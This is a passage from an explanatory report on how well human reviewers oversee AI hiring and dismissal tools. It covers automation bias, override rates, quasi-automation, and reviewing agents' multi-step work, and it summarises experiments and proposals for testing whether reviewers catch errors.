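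Staff turnover was a serious problem for these companies. The median worker who left had stayed only 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training. The researchers therefore used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire. Among workers who left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. Workers hired after a location introduced the test also stayed substantially longer than those hired before, so the test provided useful information.

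Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. Their data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 hires made after testing began. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they had learned something important, say in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people.

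A manager might accept a shorter stay in return for faster work. The researchers knew the output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and among these they found no sign that exceptions raised productivity. They concluded that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

The companies did not assign managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, so other differences between the managers could have affected the results. The data also did not record job offers, so if every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. The researchers tried to account for these problems but could not rule them out completely.

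The finding concerns averages, so individual managers may still have made some excellent exceptions. It also does not show that the test was fair to groups whose members tend to have shorter tenures. But it does mean that employers cannot tell from a high override rate alone that reviewers are correcting errors. They also need to know what happened to the people the reviewers chose.

### When AI interviews and people decide

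In a newer arrangement, AI collects the information and people make all the judgements. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a recruitment company. The company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated the applicants and made the hiring decisions in every case.

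The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or an AI interviewer. Applicants in the AI group received more job offers and were more likely to start work and to still be in the job a short time later. Among the hires whose performance was recorded, performance did not differ significantly between the groups. Most of the jobs were entry-level service roles, and some applicants refused to talk to the AI or had technical problems.

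This is good evidence that an AI can conduct an interview without harming the decisions people make afterwards. The experiment did not test whether people would correct a biased score, because it compared interviewers and did not vary the bias of a recommendation. An AI interviewer can still introduce bias earlier, for example by asking some applicants fewer follow-up questions, and a recruiter who reads only the transcript might not notice.

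The review also describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which applicants rejected by an AI thought more highly of the organisation if a manager had reviewed the decision. The studies did not show that the reviewed decisions were fairer or more accurate. An employer may therefore gain some goodwill from a review even if it does not change any decisions.

### What explains the different results

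A simple model accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose reviewers follow the tool in a share *f* of cases and make up their own minds in the rest. Each group's final selection rate is then a weighted average:

final rate = *f* × tool's rate + (1 − *f*) × reviewers' own rate

The tool in the accounting example advances 30% of men and 22% of women. If recruiters working alone would advance 30% of each but follow the tool in 90% of cases, 22.8% of the women advance and the impact ratio is 0.76. If they follow it in half of cases, the ratio is 0.87. They would have to decide for themselves in at least a quarter of cases to reach 0.8.

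In the American experiment, the results for severe bias in high-status jobs fit a share of about 81%, whichever group the tool favoured. The 55% adherence in the European experiment corresponds to a share of about 10%. These are rough figures from very different tasks, but they show that the effect of a biased tool can vary widely with its users and their working conditions.

| Study | Who reviewed | What they could examine | Result |
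|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | American adults online | Five CVs, four minutes | Largely followed the bias |
| Kaya and Bogers | Working recruiters in Denmark | The AI's list and a database of over 180,000 CVs | Reduced the bias but did not remove it |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | HR and banking professionals | Six characteristics of two applicants, with grades | Rarely followed the advice, but moved in its direction |
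| Peng and colleagues | Online workers | Eight short biographies | Removed one model's bias and kept much of another's |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring managers at 15 companies | Applications, interviews and a colour rating | Overrode a useful test and hired people who left sooner |

The clearest practical difference is whether reviewers can find candidates independently. Jobindex recruiters could search the whole database, and they found most of the people they contacted there rather than on the AI's list. A recruiter who receives only the candidates a tool has passed cannot do that. When people form their own view, it often differs from the software's. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites a comparison in which GPT-4 and recruiters showed limited agreement about real CVs.

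Access to the rejected candidates isn't enough to make reviewers correct a biased recommendation. Participants in the American experiment could see all five CVs, including those the tool hadn't recommended, and still followed it. They had less than a minute per CV and no reason to prefer one qualified candidate to another, whereas Jobindex recruiters had jobs to fill and saw about 106 candidates for each. The ratio on the portal also improved with each closer look, which is consistent with time being important but doesn't prove it.

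A severe bias does more damage than a moderate one if reviewers follow it, but they are also more likely to notice it. In a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, cited by Wilson and colleagues, people choosing between German and Turkish candidates relied less on the AI once they noticed that it was biased. In the American experiment, participants departed from the tool only when its bias was severe. When the bias was moderate, which the researchers had modelled on real software, participants copied it almost exactly. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to correct the biases that employers are most likely to encounter.

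What reviewers can see about a candidate also matters, but neither hiding nor revealing more is a simple solution. Jobindex hid names and photos, which made it harder for recruiters to add their own bias but also harder for them to notice that a list contained too few women. The European experiment displayed each applicant's sex and nationality, showed how the generic AI graded them and warned participants about discrimination, but the AI's bias still affected participants' choices.

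## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers miss errors when they stop looking closely, when they can't see the evidence, or when correcting a mistake leaves them worse off than approving it. Telling people to concentrate may help with inattention, but it doesn't help a recruiter who hasn't been given the CV or a manager who doesn't have time to read it.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists distinguish complacency from automation bias. A complacent person monitors a system less than they should because it usually works, like a supervisor who no longer opens the weekly list of productivity warnings. Automation bias affects people who look at the output but follow it instead of the evidence. For example, a manager might open a warning and sign it without considering the worker's leave record on the same screen.

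Automation bias can lead a reviewer to act on bad advice (an error of commission), for example by rejecting a qualified applicant whom the tool rated red. It can also lead a reviewer to miss a problem, such as an invented degree, because the tool didn't flag it (an error of omission).

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on automation complacency and automation bias. It found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Most line managers work this way, reviewing outputs between meetings and phone calls. Complacency affected experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

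Reliable tools make the problem worse because their errors are rare. If a tool is wrong once in 200 outputs and a reviewer checks 40 a day, they will see about one error a week, after approving about 199 correct outputs.

### Do better tools make recruiters lazier?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 freelance recruiters, at an average of about $40 an hour, to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were right. He paid a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

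He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI tools, which were right about 75%, 85% or nearly 100% of the time. He told those with a tool how accurate it was. Recruiters reviewed 12 practice applications, then the 32 that counted. For each tool, the table shows the average for recruiters without AI plus his estimate of the tool's effect.

| Tool | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
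|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Expecting mistakes made people work harder: recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. But the title overstates the result, because a good tool did not measurably reduce effort. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool.

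The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. On that scale, recruiters with the 75% tool did better, but the result is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

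Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time and effort. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. They described the better tool as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some", so we can't tell which words or numbers mattered. If the wording did, an employer could get the extra attention by describing a good tool more cautiously.

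Collins also notes that recruiters using the 85% tool would have made more correct decisions if they had always followed it. They overrode it in about 26 of every 100 cases and made about 11 fewer correct decisions as a result, so roughly 18 of the 26 overrides were wrong. The same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes. That is hard to believe, since they were right only 72% of the time on their own, so these adherence figures are best treated as rough.

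### Why checking less can be rational

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a small model. The tool gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. From this, the reviewer works out the chance that the applicant is suitable:

P(suitable | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

Here *p* is the share of applicants who are suitable, and *a* measures how precise the tool is. Checking a file always gives the right answer but takes effort *C*, measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to the reviewer. Reviewers therefore check only when the chance that the applicant is suitable, given the tool's output, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Otherwise they follow the tool.

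Suppose half the applicants are suitable and the burden of a check equals a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If *a* is 2, the tool alone is right 75% of the time. The formula reduces to *s*, so the reviewer checks everyone who scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 80% of the files, and 1% of the final decisions are wrong. If *a* is 3, the tool alone is right 87.5% of the time, and the reviewer checks only scores between 0.25 and 0.75, or 41% of the files. The share of final decisions that are wrong rises to 1.6%, even though the tool is more accurate.

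The reviewer in this example is acting reasonably, since they make 39 fewer checks per 100 files and only 0.6 more mistakes. The effort of checking matters far more. With the 75% tool, raising that effort from a tenth to a quarter lowers the share of files checked to half and raises the share of wrong decisions to 6.25%.

In practice, checks are also less reliable than the model assumes. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters who expected mistakes spent 50% longer on each application but did not make significantly more correct decisions than those with the 85% accurate tool.

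### Group patterns look like chance

Even a reviewer who never loses concentration can't see most discrimination in their own files. The CV-screening tool in the accounting example passes 30% of men and 22% of women. If a reviewer sees its results for ten men and ten women, on average 3 men and 2.2 women pass, a difference of less than one person.

Chance easily hides a difference that small. At least as many women as men pass in about 44% of such batches, and more women than men pass in 25%. If 40 reviewers each handled one batch, about ten of them would see the tool favour women. The reviewers could compare results and reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

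Experience doesn't help reviewers much, because people don't remember results as rates. A recruiter who has seen 300 applications over a year has probably seen them for several jobs, with different mixes of applicants and different cut-offs. They are more likely to remember an unusual case than a gap of eight percentage points between rates.

Reading each file more carefully may even reassure reviewers. If the tool deducts points for a career gap, every woman it rejects for that reason does have a gap. The reviewer confirms the gap each time and has no reason to question the rule.

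### The candidates nobody reads

Recruiters usually start with the people a tool recommends. Suppose 150 of 1,000 applicants would do the job well. The tool recommends 100 people, of whom 70 are suitable. A careful recruiter reads all 100 CVs and removes the 30 unsuitable applicants.

The recruiter's review caught every wrong acceptance but no wrong rejections, because the recruiter never opened the CVs of the 900 rejected applicants. Those 900 included 80 of the 150 suitable applicants. The process still looks excellent to the recruiter, because everyone left on the list can do the job.

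This also distorts what reviewers learn about the tool. A weak candidate whom the tool recommends will probably disappoint an interviewer, so the recruiter learns of the mistake, but a strong candidate whom it rejects goes to work elsewhere. After a few years, the recruiter may know of many bad recommendations and no bad rejections.

Checking a few rejected CVs isn't enough to correct this impression. Only about 9% of the 900 rejected applicants are suitable, so a recruiter who reads ten of their CVs at random will find at most one suitable person nearly four times out of five, and the tool will seem to have been right about almost everybody.

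Reading all 1,000 CVs would take nearly 17 hours even at one minute each, which is more than two working days for a single vacancy. A recruiter who can spare two hours has about seven seconds per CV. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took 20 seconds per application without AI, although they only had to judge one skill from a few facts. At that pace, 1,000 applications would take five and a half hours.

One minute is also too short for many important checks. In that time, a recruiter can notice that the software missed a qualification, but can't call a university to confirm a degree or ask an applicant to explain a gap in their résumé.

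### Checking a score against its own data

A reviewer can find an error only by using information the error hasn't affected, so checking a score against only the data that produced it is circular.

Suppose an interview tool transcribes "a team of fifty" as "a team of fifteen". It then uses the transcript to write a summary and give the candidate a low mark for leadership. The recruiter compares the mark with the summary and the summary with the transcript, and finds that they all agree. They agree because they all depend on the same mistake, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence. The recruiter could discover the mistake only by checking the recording or asking the candidate.

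Reviewers can miss many more errors when they have only the tool's own faulty data. If a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and a reviewer with independent evidence misses a fifth of those errors, 2% of the decisions end up wrong. If the reviewer has only the tool's data, nearly 10% do. The reviewer may work just as hard and feel just as confident either way.

Some recruiters and hiring managers already judge candidates from information that software has selected. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had an AI note-taker summarise each candidate's answers, then put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. The transcript was available, but the recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to review it. Another recruiter filled in candidates' scorecards from a bot's summary of the conversation.

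### Recruiters who felt in control

Many of the 22 recruiters interviewed between September and December 2025 described AI as a helper with low-level tasks, but then described workflows in which it did much more.

One director of recruitment said, "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". His team used Google's Gemini to transcribe conversations with hiring managers, pick out themes, and write the interview questions and scoring rubrics. He said the results needed little further work, but he also described a time when his team ranked candidates with an AI-written rubric that nobody had reviewed. His staff hadn't noticed that the rubric's seventh item should not have been there.

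Another recruiter had an AI agent that screened applicants and approved about 15% of them. She said she could "almost blindly" move these people on to an interview, but still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it. The interviews give her a second chance to catch wrong approvals but not wrong rejections, because rejected applicants aren't interviewed.

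Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" of hiring decisions. Each task it takes over seems too minor to count as a decision, so the recruiter has no obvious moment to object.

The study shows how this happens but not how often. The researchers found most of their participants by contacting 560 people, and they selected people who used generative AI in hiring. They relied on what recruiters told them and did not measure whether AI changed who got hired. A recruiter who carefully edits an AI-written rubric may have as much control as one who writes a rubric from scratch.

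Reliance on AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need, such as understanding a job well enough to tell whether a screening question about it is good. One junior recruiter told the researchers she was trying to become more independent of ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. Another said she would know far more about the technologies she recruited for if someone had trained her instead of letting AI write her screening questions.

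### What an override costs the reviewer

Suppose approving a recommendation takes one minute and overriding one takes ten, because the reviewer must write down a reason and get a senior manager's agreement. A reviewer has 60 recommendations, 12 of them wrong. Approving everything takes an hour. Correcting all 12 errors takes two hours and 48 minutes, even if spotting them takes no extra time. If the employer expects 60 decisions an hour, a reviewer who corrects every error will look slower than one who approves everything.

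If an employer asks reviewers for reasons only when they disagree with a tool, approval becomes the default, and the employer has no record of whether anyone examined the approved files. Asking about disagreements is still sensible, since the employer needs to know why people depart from the tool.

Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overriding the tool. If a recruiter overrides a red rating and the new employee leaves after a month, colleagues will remember who insisted on the hire. But if the recruiter follows the rating and rejects someone excellent, nobody will know. A recruiter who wants to protect their own position will therefore follow the tool when in doubt, even if they think it is probably wrong.

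Pressure to use AI can add to this. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that her company planned to give every department a corporate goal of using AI to be more productive. Another had seen recruiters try to meet their targets by using AI to edit candidates' CVs, a shortcut that "backfires" when the candidate doesn't match the CV at the interview. Reviewers in such a workplace may reasonably suspect that their managers would prefer them to override the AI less often.

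### Quasi-automation

In quasi-automation, a person only rubber-stamps the results. Wagner (2019) argues in *Liable, but Not in Control?* that organisations sometimes include this person to give the impression of human control or to have someone to blame, rather than to improve decisions.

One of Wagner's examples is a police officer at a border who receives a list of suspicious passengers from software. The officer can in theory ignore the list, but Wagner argues that in practice the officer will search everyone on it, partly because the police use the search results to test and adjust the software. The officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, but the software's developers are not. Wagner's evidence that officers always follow the list is thin, since it comes from conversations with people who know the field.

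In his other examples, the problem is more a lack of time. People in partly self-driving cars need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control, which is too long in an emergency. Facebook's content moderators had only a few seconds to review each post.

Wagner proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation. A system is more likely to be quasi-automated if the person in it:

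- has little time for each decision;
- lacks the qualifications for the task;
- carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong;
- gets little support, such as psychological help with disturbing material;
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should serve them;
- can't see all the relevant information;
- lacks the authority to change the result, or almost never uses it.

The manager who approved 50 dismissals in an hour fails on time, information and use of authority.

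A reviewer should rarely override a very accurate tool, so a very low override rate isn't enough to tell whether the reviewer was careless or the tool was right. It is still a reason to look at the reviewer's work.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person in an automated system can instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure.

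Her main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

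The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish argues that the public blamed the people nearest to the failure, who had the least control over its causes.

A line manager who signs a dismissal can be in a similar position. The vendor designed the score, the head office chose the cut-off, and somebody else decided how many cases the manager would review that morning. If the dismissal turns out to be wrong, the manager is the easiest person to identify because they signed it. American courts generally hold the employer liable under Title VII, not the individual manager, so the manager is more likely to face discipline or a damaged reputation than to owe compensation. The employer may then replace the manager without changing the cut-off.

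Naming the person responsible can improve a review. Someone whose name is on a dismissal letter has a reason to read the file, whereas members of an anonymous team can each assume that a colleague has read it. In Dell'Acqua's model, giving the reviewer more to gain from a correct decision has the same effect as making checks easier.

But this works only if reviewers answer for wrong approvals as well as wrong overrides, and if they have enough information to tell when the tool is wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had money at stake on every decision, yet most of their overrides of the 85% accurate tool were wrong. The bonus gave them a reason to be accurate but no better information about the candidates' maths skills. Wagner seems right that people with more control should accept more liability, and that nobody should carry much liability for a system they can barely influence.

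### When an agent has already done the work

In most studies, reviewers see one recommendation at a time, but an AI hiring agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. It might turn a job description into search terms, scan 2,000 profiles, write to 40 people, question the 15 who reply and give the recruiter a shortlist of eight.

Small error rates add up over such a sequence. If each of the five stages is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of searches. A recruiter who checks only the final stage, even perfectly, will still miss an earlier error in about 19% of searches.

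Early errors are also the hardest to see. Suppose the job description asks for "five years' experience" and the agent searches for five years without a break. People who took parental leave never appear in the results. With an ordinary screening tool, the employer would at least have their rejected applications on file. Here they haven't applied, so there are no rejections to review, and all eight people on the shortlist meet the requirement as the agent understood it.

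The recruiter may have to check the agent's work against the agent's own account of it, which is again circular. A full log would be better evidence, but reading hundreds of entries could take longer than doing the search by hand.

Correcting an agent is also harder than overriding a score. If the recruiter finds the mistake at the shortlist, they have to run the search again, but 40 people have already received messages and some of the eight on the shortlist may be expecting an interview. It is easier to accept a decent shortlist and fix the search terms next time, but that doesn't help the people this search missed.

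Requiring approval at every stage would catch some errors sooner, but a recruiter with 20 vacancies, each with five stages, would get 100 requests. Most of the work would be fine, and the requests would arrive while the recruiter was doing something else. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency under these conditions. An agent that asks too often trains reviewers to click "approve", but if it asks too seldom, they see only the finished result.

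In 2026, Harvard's HBS AI Institute revisited Dell'Acqua's experiment to ask what happens to people's attention when agents carry out whole workflows. The experiment can't answer that question, because its recruiters could open every application themselves and had one simple decision to make about each. People reviewing an agent's work have less information to judge it by and more work to undo if it is wrong, so results from single recommendations probably understate how much these reviewers miss.

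## What makes human review more effective?

Human reviewers catch more errors when they can change the result, have evidence the tool didn't use, have time to pay attention, and lose nothing by disagreeing with the tool. Asking them to judge a case before they see the tool's output also seems to help, although the evidence comes mainly from outside employment. In most experiments, explaining the output to people has not made them better at spotting mistakes.

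### Four conditions an employer can check

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An employer can check each of these, though some only indirectly.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. To test for it, an employer can trace what happened after the last 20 overrides. If a senior manager reversed 15 of them, or the dismissal letters went out anyway, the reviewer has little causal power. The software may also limit what reviewers can change. Narayanan (2025), in *Designing for Ethical AI*, tested eight products that build prediction models automatically and found that most gave users no meaningful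 way to change fairness settings. Reviewers without power may also disengage. In a drone-supervision experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to a crash than people with a meaningful choice.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose the right response. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this into whether the information is available, whether the reviewer notices it, and whether they interpret it correctly. The employer can check the files reviewers had in past cases where the tool was wrong. If nothing in the file pointed to the mistake, more careful reading would not have helped.

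Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean being able to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. An employer can easily count caseloads and interruptions, and can also compare how many errors reviewers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

Fitting intentions are the hardest to check, because they depend on whether the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must correct unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if correcting unfairness requires inviting people who look weaker. Employers can at least check whether a reviewer's targets conflict with reducing the risk. For example, someone whose bonus depends on cutting staff shouldn't review dismissals.

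These conditions are a definition rather than an experimental finding, and they don't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. In practice, strength in one can't make up for the absence of another. The manager who approved 50 dismissals in an hour had full authority but almost no information. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends explicit tests of reviewing power.

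Adding overseers doesn't necessarily make review more effective. When Gaube and colleagues listed the duties of everyone overseeing a hypothetical interview-scoring tool, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other.

### Explanations, training and more time

The most relevant evidence comes from five CV-screening experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees, reported in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024). Each participant judged whether 16 applicants met the criteria for a job as head of quality management at a car company, and eight of the applicants did. Most participants also saw advice, which was right about three quarters of the time. The table shows how often participants made the correct decision.

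| Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 45 seconds per CV | 68% | 73% | 58% |
| HR employees, 45 seconds | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Students, 60 seconds, some with heatmaps | 71% | 78% | 61% |
| Students, unlimited time, some with heatmaps | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Students, some with bar charts | 72% | 77% | 63% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points compared with no advice. Neither the heatmaps, which coloured the words that mattered most to the AI, nor the bar charts, which showed how far the applicant met each criterion, helped people recognise wrong advice. The bar charts should have made some mistakes obvious, because an applicant with a full green bar for every criterion had to be suitable. But people who received wrong advice with bar charts were more confident in their decisions than people who received no advice.

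Results from other fields are similar. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with an AI's help, and adding a language model's written analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or reliance on the AI. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong. Showing the AI's confidence looks more promising. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that it helped users rely less on the AI when it was wrong. But the confidence estimate has to be accurate, and a "fit" score of 90 doesn't mean the tool has a 90% chance of being right.

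An explanation can still be useful if it gives the reviewer specific facts to check, such as "no items scanned in weeks five to seven", rather than a general judgment such as "low engagement".

Experience did not protect the HR employees, who had worked in the field for about three years on average. General training may not help much either, since Green reports that automation bias survived both training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Showing people the system's mistakes during training has more support. Sterz and colleagues cite research on industrial process control in which this helped people spot errors later. An employer could collect its own tool's known mistakes, train reviewers on them, and test whether the reviewers then catch more. The training would take perhaps half a day per reviewer.

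More time made little difference when people had nothing new to look at. Accuracy after wrong advice was 61% with a 60-second limit and 62% with no limit, though these were separate experiments. Reviewers need time mainly to find things out, for example by phoning a supervisor or opening a leave record. A cap on daily cases gives them time to do this, whereas disabling the "approve" button for two minutes may only make them wait.

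### Judging before seeing the score

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, 75% of which were right. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

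When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to do something first. Only 8% of the first group's answers were right, compared with 27% of the second group's. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the extra step recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three versions of that step didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the suggestion is better than simply waiting for it.

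Participants found the more demanding versions more complex. Those who trusted the system most and most wanted to use it did worse when the system was wrong, so an employer shouldn't choose a review process by asking which one reviewers like. Too much friction can also reduce performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

A first judgement also makes people harder to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a small reasoning experiment with 27 participants. People who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, even after the analysis allowed for which answer was right. Judging first is therefore most useful for reviewers who are good at the task without the tool.

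It also works only if the tool's recommendation is really hidden. A manager who receives files only for workers the tool has flagged for dismissal already knows what it recommended. The employer can fix this by mixing in files of similar workers whom the tool did not flag.

### Evidence from outside the system

To find errors in a tool's data, a reviewer needs a source the tool did not use or produce, such as a payroll record, a sample of work or a conversation. This claim rests mostly on logic, although the Danish recruiters who ran their own searches provide some field evidence.

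Thorough human review can take a lot of time. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, argues that properly verifying a general-purpose AI's analysis means redoing it, which eliminates the time savings. This is a serious objection to checking 2,400 job applications one by one. It matters much less for dismissals, which are rarer and do more harm when they are wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends that people approve individual decisions where the stakes are high or the person is vulnerable, and monitor exceptions and overall results elsewhere.

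For hiring tools, a random sample of rejected applicants is an easier source of outside evidence. The tool in the earlier example rejected 900 of 1,000 applicants, including 80 who could do the job well. A recruiter who read 100 of the rejected CVs at three minutes each would spend five hours and find about nine suitable people. The employer could then estimate that the tool wrongly rejected between about 30 and 130 people. This is a rough estimate, but the employer would have no estimate without the sample. The recruiter should read these CVs mixed with accepted ones and without seeing scores, for the same reason as the manager reviewing dismissals.

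### Testing the reviewers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing oversight. One is to use a checklist to confirm, for example, that reviewers have been trained and that a stop button exists. The other is to test whether reviewers detect bad outputs and override them. The checklist is cheap, but an employer could satisfy every item on it and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

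An employer can run the test by planting invented files with known mistakes among the real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and correctly overturn 30 real recommendations in the same period. If the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, the tool made about 50 errors (30 ÷ 0.6) and reviewers missed 20. With only 20 planted files, the true catch rate could be from about 39% to 78%, so reviewers could have missed from 8 to 47 errors. Getting a useful figure takes several months of testing.

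Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans, and employers could similarly plant test files among those that reviewers check. Langer and colleagues discuss tests of this general kind but report no results from employment, so the benefit in that setting is plausible but unproven. Planted files must describe invented people, and someone must remove them before anybody acts on them. Reviewers should know that the employer runs such tests, but not which files are planted.

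Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overrides, where the person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental ones, where they reject correct advice. If a tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, two reviewers who each override it 20 times can have opposite effects. One who makes 16 corrective overrides and 4 detrimental ones reduces the number of wrong decisions to 8, while one who makes 4 corrective overrides and 16 detrimental ones raises it to 32.

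Override rates can help an employer choose what to investigate, although neither a very low rate nor a high one proves much by itself. If the employer assigns cases at random, a reviewer who overrides 2% while colleagues override 15% deserves a closer look, and so does a sudden drop after a software update. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities.

### Asking the person affected

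The worker often knows a fact that would change the decision, such as a broken scanner, an agreed break or a shift spent training a colleague. A reviewer can probably get evidence from outside the system most easily by giving her the figures and asking for her account before deciding. She needs to see the actual data to correct any mistakes in it.

An appeal after the decision is a weaker safeguard. Green points out that it puts the burden on someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know they can appeal or have the means to do so. Appeals can also be slow, and a dismissed worker still has to pay rent while waiting. Employers should therefore not treat a low number of appeals as a sign that their decisions are accurate. They should still offer appeals, ideally decided by someone who did not take part in the first decision, and record the kinds of error they reveal.

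### Should the employer use the tool at all?

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, he argues, the promise of human review makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers received. When critics objected, the agency described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green argues that relying on human review in this way lets institutions and vendors take credit for good results while front-line staff take the blame for bad ones.

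If people must often override a tool because it is unreliable, he thinks its owner should improve it or stop using it. Adding a reviewer won't solve the problem if the reviewer overrides the wrong cases. American judges often departed from risk scores in ways that kept more people in jail before trial and widened racial disparities. Even perfect reviewers could not justify a tool with an unacceptable purpose. By the same reasoning, careful checking would not make it acceptable to dismiss workers because software had accurately predicted that they would join a union.

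Green would instead require the institution to justify the tool before using it. It would have to show in writing that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that the tool is accurate and fair for that task. It would also need experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use the tool, showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would review this evidence and could refuse permission. A private employer has no electorate, but it could submit the evidence to workers' representatives or an independent auditor. It shouldn't rely on a chatbot's opinion, because the answers from all ten language models that Guey and colleagues tested favored AI-assisted hiring over hiring by people alone.

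One reply is that human decisions are also biased and inaccurate. HR employees in Cecil and colleagues' experiment misjudged 32% of CVs when they had no advice. Requiring a tool to be flawless could therefore keep a worse process in place. Green accepts that algorithms can be more accurate and consistent than officials, so the disagreement is partly about who bears the burden of proof. The fairest trial would compare the old process, the tool alone and the tool with reviewers.

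Some errors appear only after applicants change their behaviour or a vendor updates the software, so no test before launch can catch them. Green also calls for continued monitoring. The limits of testing suggest that approval should expire after a fixed period or a major update.

The cost of the procedure is a stronger objection. Langer and colleagues note that testing reviewers takes expertise and often several studies, and that legal uncertainty could discourage small businesses from using AI. But they warn that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Vendors could share the cost by testing their tools with reviewers once and giving every customer the results, though each employer would still have to check its own working conditions.

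Green's general verdict on reviewers seems too harsh. He cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and Sterz and colleagues point to other successes. The burden of proof he proposes is still right for dismissals, where a mistake costs someone their income, but it would be excessive for a tool that suggests shifts that workers can freely swap.

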